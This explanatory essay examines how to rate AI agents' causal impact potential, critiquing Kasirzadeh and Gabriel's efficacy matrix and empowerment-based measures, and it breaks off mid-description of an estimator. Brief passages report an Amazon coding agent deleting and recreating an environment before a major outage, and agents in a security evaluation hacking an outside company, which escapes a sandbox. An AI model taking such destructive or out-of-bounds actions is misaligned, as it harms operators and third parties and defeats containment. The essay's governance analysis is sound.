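# Standardising the assessment of AI agents' causal impact potential

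## What causal impact potential means and why a common measure is sought

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions, usually through tools, with limited step-by-step direction from a person. Some agents do little more than send meeting reminders, while others place trades or drive cars on public roads. An agent's causal impact potential is how much it could change its surroundings, and there is no agreed way to rate it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) offered a first rating scheme in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and, in a footnote, asked companies, safety researchers and governance bodies to develop common tools. Developing them would mean settling what the quantity is, how to measure it, and how to compare an agent in a hospital with one on a stock exchange.

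The starting example compares two financial systems. An AI adviser recommends trades and a person decides whether to place them, while an AI trader places orders itself, in transactions worth millions of dollars. Even if both favour the same trades, a person can reject a bad recommendation from the adviser, whereas a bad order from the trader goes through before anyone reads the log. The same difference exists between a medical system that suggests diagnoses to a physician and one that administers treatment through connected devices. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, draws a similar contrast between a chatbot that advises a human hacker and an agent that carries out the intrusion.

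The difference between an adviser and a trader lies mostly in the software around the model. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) uses "model" for the large language model alone, which has no memory from one call to the next and cannot act. An agent wraps the model in a loop of reading the current state, choosing an action, executing it and observing the result. The harness, which CSET and others call scaffolding, is the software that runs this loop, passes the model's requests to tools and controls what information the model receives at each step. A tool is anything the model can use through the harness, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a broker's order system. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent's action space as whatever it can reach through its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate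 with. A login to the brokerage account would add only one item to the adviser's action space but would increase its potential considerably.

There is no agreed line between AI agents and other AI systems. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, counts any AI system whose tools let it take actions as an agent. Singapore's government acknowledged the lack of consensus in the governance framework for agents it published in January 2026, according to Raji and Bashir's literature review, *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel require goal-directed action under limited external control, yet they also rate the original ChatGPT-3.5, which could only talk, and allow that some of their cases may be "proto-agents". The boundary matters less for a rating scale, because a system can be rated zero.

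### What the term covers

Causal impact potential is how much an agent could change its surroundings in a given deployment, judged in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the phrase without defining it, but they do define efficacy, an agent's ability to perceive and causally affect its environment. They grade efficacy by combining the agent's control over outcomes with the kind of environment it acts in, and call it a "loose proxy" for causal power, meaning the scope of what an agent can do in domains that matter. Which domains matter is a value judgement, and they judge an environment's importance by its bearing on human life and well-being. An agent that rearranged every grain of sand on an uninhabited island would therefore have very little impact in their sense, despite the large physical change.

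Causal impact potential is easy to confuse with autonomy, which is how far an agent acts without human intervention. Many factory robots run for long periods with no operator, yet *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) points out that they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. Anthropic's researchers found a similar difference in ordinary use when they had the company's model, Claude, score a sample of 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Calls that sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while calls that moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. These scores are a model's estimates about single calls, some of which may have been simulations, and risk is not quite the same as potential. Still,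 they show that a more autonomous call can be less risky.

Causal impact potential is also different from skill. AlphaGo has mastered Go, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it only one step above the bottom of their efficacy scale because it can change only the position on a simulated board. A much less skilled agent with write access to a hospital's infusion pumps would have far more causal impact potential.

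Risk adds likelihood and harm to causal impact potential. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which combines an event's probability with the magnitude of its consequences. If a firm runs two trading agents with the same account access and order limits, one tested for a year and the other installed this morning, they have equal potential but different risk. Potential also does not depend on whether a change is for the better, since a correct dose and a wrong one can alter a patient's condition equally. Some papers do not fully separate potential from risk. The impact score in *Recursive Governance* (2026), a scheme for rating agents in companies, is the maximum potential harm from a wrong output, which excludes likelihood but includes harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel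 move in a single sentence from levels of potential impact to "associated risk".

An agent's past actions can understate its potential impact. Anthropic's researchers judged that only 0.8% of the actions in their sample looked irreversible. That figure helps describe how people used agents in late 2025 and early 2026, but it is a poor guide to what those agents could have done. An agent with permission to delete a company's customer database could still delete it, even if it has only ever read from it. The gap between what agents have done and what they could do may be wide in general, since the same researchers concluded that people grant models less latitude than the models can handle.

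### The baseline

Suppose a share price falls 3% on the day a trading agent starts work. How much of the fall the agent caused depends on what we compare that day with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, examined the possible comparisons for the related problem of training agents not to disrupt their surroundings more than a task requires.

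An agent's impact is better measured against inaction than against the more obvious baseline, the world as it stood before the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would have gone if the agent had done nothing, or if nobody had ever switched it on. Krakovna and colleagues test the starting-state baseline in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it. The training penalty counts this irreversible change against the agent, which had no part in it, so the agent learns to take the dish off the belt before the customer gets it. With the inaction baseline, the agent isn't penalised when the customer eats the dish, because that would have happened anyway.

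Using inaction as the baseline can also cause problems in training. In another toy world, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. Because the vase breaks in the do-nothing world, an intact vase counts as a continuing departure from the baseline, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this with stepwise inaction, which compares the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing at its latest step. This baseline requires extra work to catch delayed effects. If an agent sets a vase on the belt, the vase breaks two steps later, so one has to project both worlds forward to see the difference.

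For rating an agent before deployment, plain inaction seems a good enough baseline. It can lead an agent to put the vase back only if the measure serves as the agent's incentive, and a rating need not do so. Rescuing the vase should count as an impact anyway, because preventing something changes the world. But inaction can mean either that the agent stops acting partway through a task or that it was never deployed. A driverless car that does nothing at motorway speed causes a crash, so a car that never left the depot is the fairer comparison when the question is what the deployment could change. The baseline also depends on what would have happened without the agent. A trading agent's own contribution may be small if the firm would otherwise have hired a human to place much the same orders, but it is large if nobody would have done the job. A rating is incomplete unless it states which of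 these alternatives is the baseline.

### The four dimensions and their forerunners

Efficacy is one of four properties that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use to describe an agent. They grade each property on six levels, from 0 to 5.

| Dimension | What it grades | Step 0 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without external direction or control | Depends entirely on the person or system it acts for | Performs all tasks without oversight |
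| Efficacy | Perceiving and causally affecting the environment | Observes only | Comprehensive control of a physical environment |
| Goal complexity | How complicated a goal the agent can form or pursue | Has no goal | Generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones |
| Generality | Breadth of roles, contexts and tasks | Performs no task in any domain | Performs every human cognitive task |

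An "agentic profile" lists an agent's four ratings side by side without adding them up. A Waymo driverless car rates higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools on efficacy (4 against 3) but lower on generality (2 against 3). A single total would hide differences in what the two systems can do, such as the car's ability to run somebody over and Claude's ability to write a contract.

Earlier work had proposed similar ideas. In 2023, Chan and colleagues named "directness of impact" as one of four characteristics that make a system more agentic, alongside underspecification (reaching a goal without instructions on how), goal-directedness and long-term planning. Directness is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world with no human in between. Chan and colleagues treat it as the characteristic most closely related to autonomy. It describes how an effect comes about more than how large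 it is; a thermostat, for example, acts directly but changes only one room. Chaffer and colleagues came closer in December 2024 with "impact potential", the scope and scale of the consequences of an agent's actions, which they used with three other attributes to sort agents into four risk tiers. Their tiers rely on examples, such as judicial systems under high risk and personal assistants under minimal risk, but a personal assistant with a bank login would not fit the minimal-risk tier.

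### Why assessors' ratings need to match

A common measure is sought mainly to support regulation in proportion to risk, the approach behind the EU's AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Regulators who want to place light duties on harmless systems and heavy duties on dangerous ones need a way to tell them apart. Without it, according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, low-impact systems face excessive rules and high-impact ones have inadequate safeguards. If two assessors read the same scale differently, a regulator can impose excessive rules on one copy of a product and require inadequate safeguards for another.

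Buyers comparing two offers want to know whether the ratings attached to them mean the same thing, and NIST lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of AI evaluation reports. Developers want to know in advance which duties they will face and who pays when something goes wrong. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that the European think tank published with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes five levels of agent autonomy to guide courts and insurers, with liability moving from users towards developers as the level rises. The proposal is modelled on British law on self-driving vehicles. Autonomy is a sensible basis for deciding who was in control, but an insurer could not use it to estimate how large a claim might be.

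A growing number of schemes rate agents, but they measure different things. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) gives a typical tool-using agent 25 points, an average of 2.08 per risk dimension. This places it in Tier 3, "High Risk", mainly because of the number of systems it reaches and routes it opens for data to leak. *Recursive Governance* uses an impact score from 1 to 10, which the head of the business line assigns and the chief risk officer countersigns. Anthropic also uses a scale from 1 to 10, but has a language model rate the risk of single tool calls. If one vendor rates its agent "Tier 3" and another rates its agent "impact 7", a buyer cannot tell from those ratings which agent could do more.

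### What the 2025 footnote asks for

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel concede that their efficacy ratings apply only before the event and as rules of thumb. In footnote 16, attached to that concession, they describe the matrix as initial guidance only. The relative weightings between simulated, mediated (where the agent reaches the outside world only through people) and physical domains may need adjustment for specific use cases. They suggest that adding speed of action, scale of impact and thresholds of reversibility as dimensions could make the matrix more useful. They also ask for refinement with input from industry practitioners, safety researchers and governance bodies, and hope that this "collaborative standardization work" will produce assessment tools and benchmarks for evaluating agents' causal impact potential consistently.

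The footnote makes a modest request, with no deadline, no named convener and no position on whether one set of weights should serve every sector. Official work on agent standards has since started, though with other priorities. NIST launched an initiative in early 2026 with three pillars, which ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity.

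The footnote's terms differ in meaning. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines a standard as a document that rests on consensus, has the approval of a recognised body, and provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The efficacy matrix has neither the consensus nor the approval, so for now it is a proposal.

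A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that different people can apply to different systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, says that automated benchmarks are a common instrument but cannot meet every evaluation objective, and that consistent practice in using them is only beginning to emerge. A benchmark shows what an agent did in the test, so inferring what it could do in a particular bank takes further argument.

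The term "assessment tool" is broader and covers any procedure, from a questionnaire to a battery of software tests, that turns information about an agent into a rating. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own objectives. This design is reasonable because AI uses vary so much, but it is in tension with the footnote. A hospital and a bank that each build an assessment to suit their needs may both learn a good deal and still be unable to compare results.

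The unit of assessment, meaning what receives the rating, can be a model, a model with its tools, or one particular deployment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that a single model's profile may vary hugely with its environment and tools, and they favour regular reappraisal of each deployment. Wiedmann and colleagues measured how much the set-up matters, at least for task success, by giving coding agents four scientific problems and varying five parts of the configuration. The information an agent received affected its score more than its time limit or the size of its model did. About 54% of the variation in scores occurred between repeated runs of the same configuration, so even a fully specified agent does not have one fixed level of performance.

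A model's developer may not see enough of a deployment to rate it. For example, Anthropic could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered through its public interface ever took place. A model that only advises on trades can look the same to the developer as one that makes them, although the firm that connected the model to the market knows which it is using.

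## The efficacy matrix: control combined with environment

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's efficacy from E.0 to E.5 based on its environment type and its control level, which is how far it can alter outcomes within that environment. A table gives the rating for each combination.

### Control levels and environment types

There are four control levels. An observation-only agent can perceive its environment but cannot change it. A constrained agent has few actions or weak ones, and its changes are typically local and temporary. (The paper calls this level "minor impact" in the definitions and "constrained" in the matrix.) An agent with intermediate control has many actions or more powerful ones. It can make substantial and lasting changes across several systems, sometimes pushing them into a new equilibrium that would not have arisen naturally. An agent with comprehensive control can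 reshape many aspects of its environment and comes close to controlling it fully. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest quantifying these levels with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can determine what it later perceives.

The definitions of the constrained and intermediate levels mix the number of actions an agent can take with the size of their effects. An agent whose only permission is to delete a hospital's patient records qualifies as constrained because its set of actions is limited, and as intermediate because its one action is unusually powerful.

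The three environment types are simulated, mediated and physical. In a simulated environment, an agent acts within an artificial space that has controlled boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, it can affect the outside world only through people, who must interpret its output, make a decision or act before anything physical changes. In a physical environment, it handles objects directly, and people can't simply reset the results.

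Persistence counts twice under these definitions, because lasting change raises an agent's control level and is also part of what makes an environment physical.

### The matrix and its additive rule

| Control level | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

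For E.5, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the examples of fully autonomous humanoid robots and systems that control critical infrastructure. They state no formula, but the nine cells above E.0 follow one. Number the control levels from 1 (constrained) to 3 (comprehensive) and the environment types from 1 (simulated) to 3 (physical). Then:

efficacy = control + environment − 1

An agent with intermediate control (2) of a physical environment (3) rates 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. One step of control raises the rating as much as one step of environment, so an agent that drops a step on one and gains a step on the other keeps its rating.

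An agent rates E.3 if it has comprehensive control of a simulation, intermediate control of a mediated environment, or constrained control of a physical environment. The scale from E.0 to E.5 is ordinal, so the formula ranks the combinations, including ties, but does not measure how much more impact an E.4 agent could have than an E.3 agent. Because "E.3" alone could refer to any of three combinations, an assessor should report the control level and environment type with the rating.

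Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take the tie between constrained physical agents and intermediate mediated ones as a sign that an environment can "amplify even limited capabilities". But amplification suggests multiplying the scores for control and environment, whereas the matrix adds them. Moving an agent from a simulated to a physical environment therefore raises its rating by two levels, whatever its control. Multiplying the same numbers would make that move worth 2 points for a constrained agent and 6 for a comprehensive one. It would also break the three-way tie, with the mediated agent scoring 4 and the other two scoring 3. The paper gives no argument for adding rather than multiplying.

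In the bottom row, where control is 0, the formula would give 0, 1 and 2 from left to right, but all three cells are E.0. This is sensible, since an agent that can change nothing has no impact in any environment, but it means that the first bit of control raises the rating sharply in a physical environment. A hospital system that only reads a patient's vital signs rates E.0. If the hospital lets it adjust one setting on one infusion pump, its rating rises to E.3, and all further increases in its control can add only two more levels in total.

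It is also unclear which systems belong in the bottom row. If a nurse responds to the hospital system's alarm, the system has influenced the patient through a human intermediary, which would make it a constrained agent in a mediated environment (E.2). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel justify the zeros by saying that observation-only systems have no *direct* causal influence, but agents in the mediated column have no direct influence either. On a strict reading, E.0 fits only systems whose output nobody acts on.

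### Four ratings from 2025

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems to illustrate the scale. The ratings date from April 2025 and describe the systems as they were then.

AlphaGo rates E.1, for constrained control of a simulated environment, because it cannot change the rules of Go and affects only the outcome of the game. But the same passage describes AlphaGo as having "complete mastery" of Go, and the paper introduces control as control over outcomes. If winning at will counts as comprehensive control, AlphaGo would rate E.3. The rating depends on whether "control" means the power to get a particular result or the range of changes an agent can make. Even the range is open to argument, because a footnote on goal complexity describes AlphaGo's action space as having more possible variations than there are atoms in the universe. E.1 seems the better rating because nothing AlphaGo does on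 the board changes anything outside it, but that reason concerns the environment, which the matrix rates separately and where AlphaGo is already in the lowest column.

ChatGPT-3.5 has an efficacy rating of E.2 because it has constrained control of a mediated environment. It can influence what people think and decide, but it cannot act online or affect the physical world unless a person does something. The paper describes E.2 as "an intermediate level of efficacy", which is easy to confuse with intermediate *control*, which would be E.3 in a mediated environment.

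Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is rated E.3. It acts mainly through people, but it can also affect the world more directly through API calls (requests from one program to another). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not say which cell it belongs in. Intermediate control of a mediated environment fits best, although a call that changes a record in another company's database does not go through a person.

A Waymo driverless car rates E.4, for intermediate control of a physical environment. It makes lasting changes to the flow of traffic, with consequences for passengers and other vehicles, and can undo few or none of its actions. The paper notes that the car operates only in transport but still has a significant impact there. AlphaGo also operates in only one domain, which is partly why its control was rated as constrained. An assessor who counted this limit against the car too could rate it E.3, the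 same as Claude, without breaking any stated rule.

### Bank transfers and software releases

When an agent sends a bank transfer, its environment does not fit any of the three types. The environment is not simulated, because the money is real, and it is not mediated, because nobody has to interpret or approve the transfer. The agent does not act on any tangible object, so the environment is not physical as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it.

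The AI trader from the paper's opening example has the same problem. With intermediate control, it would rate E.2 if an assessor called its environment simulated, E.3 if mediated and E.4 if physical. The middle option, mediated, would give the trader the same rating as an AI adviser with the same level of control, although the paper used this pair to show why a fine-grained scale was necessary. An assessor could separate them by giving the trader a higher control level, but that would use the control level to make up for a missing environment type.

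Software releases can have effects well beyond one account. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing business, let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make certain changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* cites a Financial Times report that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour outage followed, mainly affecting China. Amazon blames user error and calls the involvement of AI a coincidence. Fortune (2026) adds that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, until someone deleted the reference. A rating of potential depends more on what the agent had permission to do than on who was to blame. If the Financial Times is right, Kiro's permissions were enough to take down a service for half a day through software alone.

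EU officials already call the missing category "virtual" environments. The European Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025) announced non-binding guidance on which software counts as an AI system under the AI Act. According to Data Protection Report (2025), a legal blog, the guidance covers systems that influence physical or virtual environments, and it lists digital spaces, data flows and software ecosystems as examples of virtual ones. A "virtual" column would give the bank transfer a place in the matrix. However, the board a Go program plays on is also a digital space, so the column would have to separate closed systems from those connected to people's money and services.

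Measuring how connected an environment is might work better than adding another type of environment. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) defines the permeability of a digital market where AI agents trade with one another as how much the market and the outside economy can affect each other. The paper argues that such a market must be at least slightly permeable to have any value. It cites the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse usually attributed to automated trading algorithms, as a warning of what could spill out of a highly permeable market. By this measure, a Go board is almost impermeable and a live payment network is very permeable, though both are digital.

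Permeability would be harder to assess than an environment type, though. Tomašev and colleagues describe it as a collective property that no single actor controls and that depends partly on how much of all economic activity goes through the market. An assessor could not work it out from one agent's permissions, and it could rise without any change in the agent.

### People as intermediaries

For the same level of control, an agent that acts through people rates one step lower than one that acts on objects directly. The lower rating makes sense if people often stop bad outputs from having an effect, but they may not. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% reported following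 its advice.

That figure is self-reported, and it does not show whether the advice participants rejected was bad. They were an effective check if the advice they ignored was mostly bad, but if they ignored advice at random, three-quarters of the bad advice would have got through. People can also defer to machines when the danger is physical. Chan and colleagues cite research on emergencies in which people followed robots into further danger because they attributed the robots' behaviour to a capable and responsible designer.

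Chan and colleagues treat directness of impact as a matter of degree, which suits these cases better than a yes-or-no category. If a trader approves all of an AI adviser's recommendations without reading them, the adviser has nearly as much effect as an agent that places the orders itself. The adviser would still be in the mediated column, along with one whose user checks every figure.

People are also part of the environment that an agent changes. *Tailored to you* (2026) reviews experiments in which sycophantic advice from language models, which flatters or agrees too readily, reduced people's intentions to benefit others. The advice affects the user directly, during the conversation. A companion chatbot's most important effect may well be on the user's state of mind.

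The number of users complicates the rating further. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025, just before Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published their ratings, and it now has more than 1.2 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The effects of one conversation may be local and temporary, as the constrained level requires. But if one user in 10,000 acted on the same mistaken health advice, that would be 50,000 people at the 2025 figure and 120,000 at the current one. An assessor who looked at the whole service could defend intermediate control (E.3) or even comprehensive control (E.4), which would give a chatbot the same rating as a driverless car.

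Part of the problem is that the two ratings may apply to different units. The Waymo rating is for a vehicle, while the ChatGPT rating could be for a conversation or the entire service. It would be fairer to compare one conversation with one car, or the whole service with the whole fleet. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list scale among the dimensions that could be added to the matrix, but currently an assessor can account for it only by raising the control level.

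### Robot vacuum cleaners and leaky simulations

A robot vacuum cleaner moves around a home and picks up objects with no human in between, so its environment is physical. Even with constrained control, the lowest level for any agent that acts, it rates E.3, above ChatGPT-3.5 and level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. A vacuum cleaner might suck up an earring or knock over a lamp, but it is hard to believe that it could change as much as a language model that can operate a computer.

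Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want the environment type to reflect the consequences for human life and well-being, but they mistakenly use whether an environment is physical as a proxy for how much is at stake. The proxy works well enough for a motorway or a hospital ward, but not for a living-room floor. Any agent that acts in a physical environment rates at least E.3, however minor the consequences.

Ratings in the simulated column can also be too low. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that agents in fully contained or simulated environments may need only basic controls, because any harm would generally stay inside. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation hacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident. The label "simulated" therefore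 partly reflects what the people running a test intend, and an agent may still act outside the simulation.

In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that safety researchers worry about highly capable agents escaping confinement. The matrix does not account for this possibility, which matters most for the agents most able to escape. An assessor could rate a confined agent twice, once assuming the boundary holds and once assuming the agent has reached the live systems outside it. The gap between the two ratings would show how much depends on the boundary, and so how strong the evidence that it holds needs to be.

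### The reply that the ratings are heuristics

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's general reply to hard cases is that the ratings are heuristics that apply only in advance, and that finding out how a specific system can or cannot influence the world takes closer study, including analysis of the sector where it will operate. This is a good answer for the vacuum cleaner, because anyone who knows household appliances would quickly see how little it can do. It also helps with the bank transfer. A payments specialist could establish which accounts the agent can reach, how much it can send and whether the bank can recall the money, without deciding if a bank balance is a tangible object. Tomašev and colleagues also expect decisions to vary by sector. They suggest that higher-risk sectors may require agents to be tested in an impermeable sandbox first, while low-risk sectors may not.

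The reply works less well if regulators use the rating to decide which agents get closer study. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want oversight to scale with efficacy, with the most rigorous reserved for E.5. An overrated vacuum cleaner would then get an unnecessary review. But if an assessor put a payment agent in the simulated column because it only touches software, the agent might be rated E.2 and get no sector analysis, so nobody would find the error. Until the matrix has a place for such agents, it would be safer to rate them in the physical column and let a sector specialist argue for a lower rating.

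## Empowerment as a measure of control

The control levels in the efficacy matrix rest on verbal descriptions, so two assessors can read them differently. In a footnote to their April 2025 preprint, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest calculating the level from an agent's empowerment instead. (A later version of the preprint appeared in Nature as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026), with the same four dimensions.)

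Empowerment comes from research on how animals and robots adapt. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a single quantity that any organism could use to decide which situations to prefer. Nearby sugar gives a bacterium more options, as high rank does for a chimpanzee and money in the bank does for a person. Players of the board game Othello also tend to do better when they have more moves available. But counting the available actions is not enough, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results.

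### Channel capacity

Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's surroundings as a communication channel. The agent puts a signal in by acting and gets some of it back through its sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information that the agent's actions could carry to what it later senses:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S is what it senses afterwards. p(a) is the set of probabilities with which it picks each action. I(A; S) is the mutual information between the two, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result:

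I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what the agent will sense, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. "Max" means the highest value over every way of choosing between the actions.

Suppose an agent can send four commands to an infusion pump, and each reliably produces a different flow rate. If the agent picks the commands with equal probability, the four rates are equally likely and H(S) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The command determines the rate, so H(S | A) is 0 and empowerment is 2 bits. If a nurse locks the pump so that no command changes the rate, H(S) and empowerment are both 0, although the agent can still send all four commands.

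Empowerment is lower when actions have unreliable effects. If the pump has two rates and runs at the one the agent didn't choose 10% of the time, empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits. If the pump picks its rate at random regardless of the command, empowerment is 0, even though the rate keeps changing.

When the outcomes of actions aren't random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani illustrate this in *Empowerment* (2013) with a maze of 10 by 10 cells. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, which gives 3,125 possible sequences of five actions, but many of them end in the same cell. Empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined cells, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best-connected ones, where it can reach 46.

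### Sensors and time horizons

An agent's empowerment depends on what it can sense as well as what it can change. Klyubin and colleagues intended this because they wanted a measure that an organism could work out without a "god's eye view" of the world. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that can push a box in a grid world. If the agent senses only its own position, the box doesn't affect its empowerment. If it also senses where the box is, its empowerment rises near the box, although it can't push the box any further than before.

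Empowerment measures an agent's control over its own observations, so it can overstate or understate the agent's impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect the empowerment of an observation-only agent to approach zero, but an agent with read-only access to 1,024 different patient files can choose which one to see. That choice gives it log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, of empowerment, even though it cannot alter any file. Conversely, a trading agent that moves a share price but never reads prices has no empowerment over them.

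An assessor can avoid both errors by defining S as the state of the environment, excluding what the agent is looking at. The read-only agent then scores 0. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) partly take this approach in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They define empowerment over underlying states but still have to estimate it from the text the agent sees.

Empowerment also depends on the number of steps it is measured over. Over a single step, an agent shut in a small room can have as much empowerment as one in an open field, provided the first agent is not next to a wall. Over 100 steps, an agent in the maze could get from any cell to any other, so every position would have the same empowerment. A short horizon could therefore miss most of what a trading agent can do in a day, while a very long one might not distinguish two agents that eventually reach the same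 states.

Most calculations also assume that the agent fixes its sequence of actions in advance. Salge and colleagues cite work showing that empowerment can be higher when an agent reacts to what it senses along the way, as language model agents do at every step. Other agents can also affect empowerment. In some shared environments, one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses it, so a trading agent's rating might fall when a competitor arrives, even if its own software hasn't changed.

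### The 0-to-1 scale

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate the levels of control using an impact variable between 0 and 1, which they attribute to Klyubin and colleagues. Control is constrained if the agent scores above 0 but below 0.33, intermediate from 0.33 to below 0.67, and comprehensive from 0.67 to 1.

The 2005 paper contains no such scale. Klyubin and colleagues measure empowerment in bits, with no general upper limit, and report values from 2.807 to 4.322 for their simulated agents. Even the four-command pump agent, at 2 bits, would exceed a scale that ended at 1. The footnote gives no method for converting bits into a score.

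An agent's empowerment can be converted to a score by dividing it by the most that any agent could have in the same environment, which is the logarithm of the number of possible states. The score then depends on how the assessor describes the environment. Suppose one assessor describes a hospital room by the pump's four flow rates and four positions of the patient's bed. This gives 16 states and a maximum of 4 bits, so the pump agent, which has 2 bits of empowerment, scores 2/4 = 0.5. A second assessor adds 16 possible positions of the window blinds, which gives 256 states and a maximum of 8 bits. The same agent now scores 2/8 = 0.25, which moves it from intermediate to constrained control and from E.4 to E.3 in the physical column of the efficacy matrix.

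A vendor could lower an agent's rating by describing the environment in more detail. A vendor who wanted to advertise a powerful product could divide by the logarithm of the number of *actions* instead. The pump agent would then score 2/2 = 1, the top of the comprehensive band, because all of its commands work, and a thermostat with two settings would get the same score.

Agreeing on a list of states would not solve another problem with the cut-offs. Bits are logarithms, so an agent can score 0.67 while controlling far fewer than two-thirds of the states. On a list of a million states, an agent that could reach about 10,500 of them, or 1%, would qualify as "comprehensive". A smaller example comes from one of the 2005 experiments, in which an agent far from the source of a signal has a sensor with 16 possible readings. Its empowerment is 2.807 bits, equivalent to a free choice among seven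 readings. This agent would score 0.70 on the 0-to-1 scale and have "comprehensive" control, although Klyubin and colleagues present it as having less control than the agents near the source, which can get all 16 readings.

Leaving the result in bits avoids the division, but the result still depends on how the assessor describes the states. If an agent can set a pump to any rate up to 100 millilitres an hour, an assessor who counts in whole millilitres will find about 6.6 bits, and one who counts in tenths will find about 10. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), which proposes measuring empowerment per joule of energy, states the resolution of the observations as part of the measure. An assessor of an AI agent could likewise report the bits along with the list of states, the resolution and the number of steps. Two ratings would be comparable only if all three matched.

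### What an agent could do and what it does

Klyubin and colleagues designed empowerment to measure what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. Because the formula takes a maximum, the agent's habits do not affect the result. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes empowerment as a property of a state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, independent of the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions). Empowerment therefore measures capacity, which is close to what causal impact potential requires.

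Song and colleagues instead measure *effective* empowerment. They drop the maximum and calculate the mutual information between the actions an agent actually takes and the states that follow. If an agent always sends the pump the same command, its effective empowerment is 0, while its capacity remains 2 bits.

Effective empowerment depends on skill and habits as well as permissions. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid-world game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The agents had the same moves available throughout. Letting an agent remember its last three steps raised its effective empowerment in the puzzle from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

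In these games, Song and colleagues could also calculate capacity, and they compared it with effective empowerment. As they added boxes to the grid or disks to the puzzle, the agents' effective empowerment fell relative to capacity. Dividing effective empowerment by capacity gives a score for how much of the available control the agent uses. But a low score can mean either that an agent is harmless or that it has not yet found its most powerful options, which it could quickly do after a model upgrade.

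Assessors need to measure capacity but can usually measure only effective empowerment. The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, and a language model can produce almost any text as an action, so nobody could try them all for a real deployment. Measuring effective empowerment requires only a record of what the agent did.

### Estimating empowerment from text

The usual way to estimate effective empowerment is to count how often each action leads to each state, but this breaks down when the states come as text. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, yet a program that compares exact wording would count them as two. Song and colleagues built an estimator called EELMA to get round this. It works in four steps:

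1. Record many runs of the agent. From each run, draw sets of three items: what the agent saw, what it did, and what it saw a random number of steps later.
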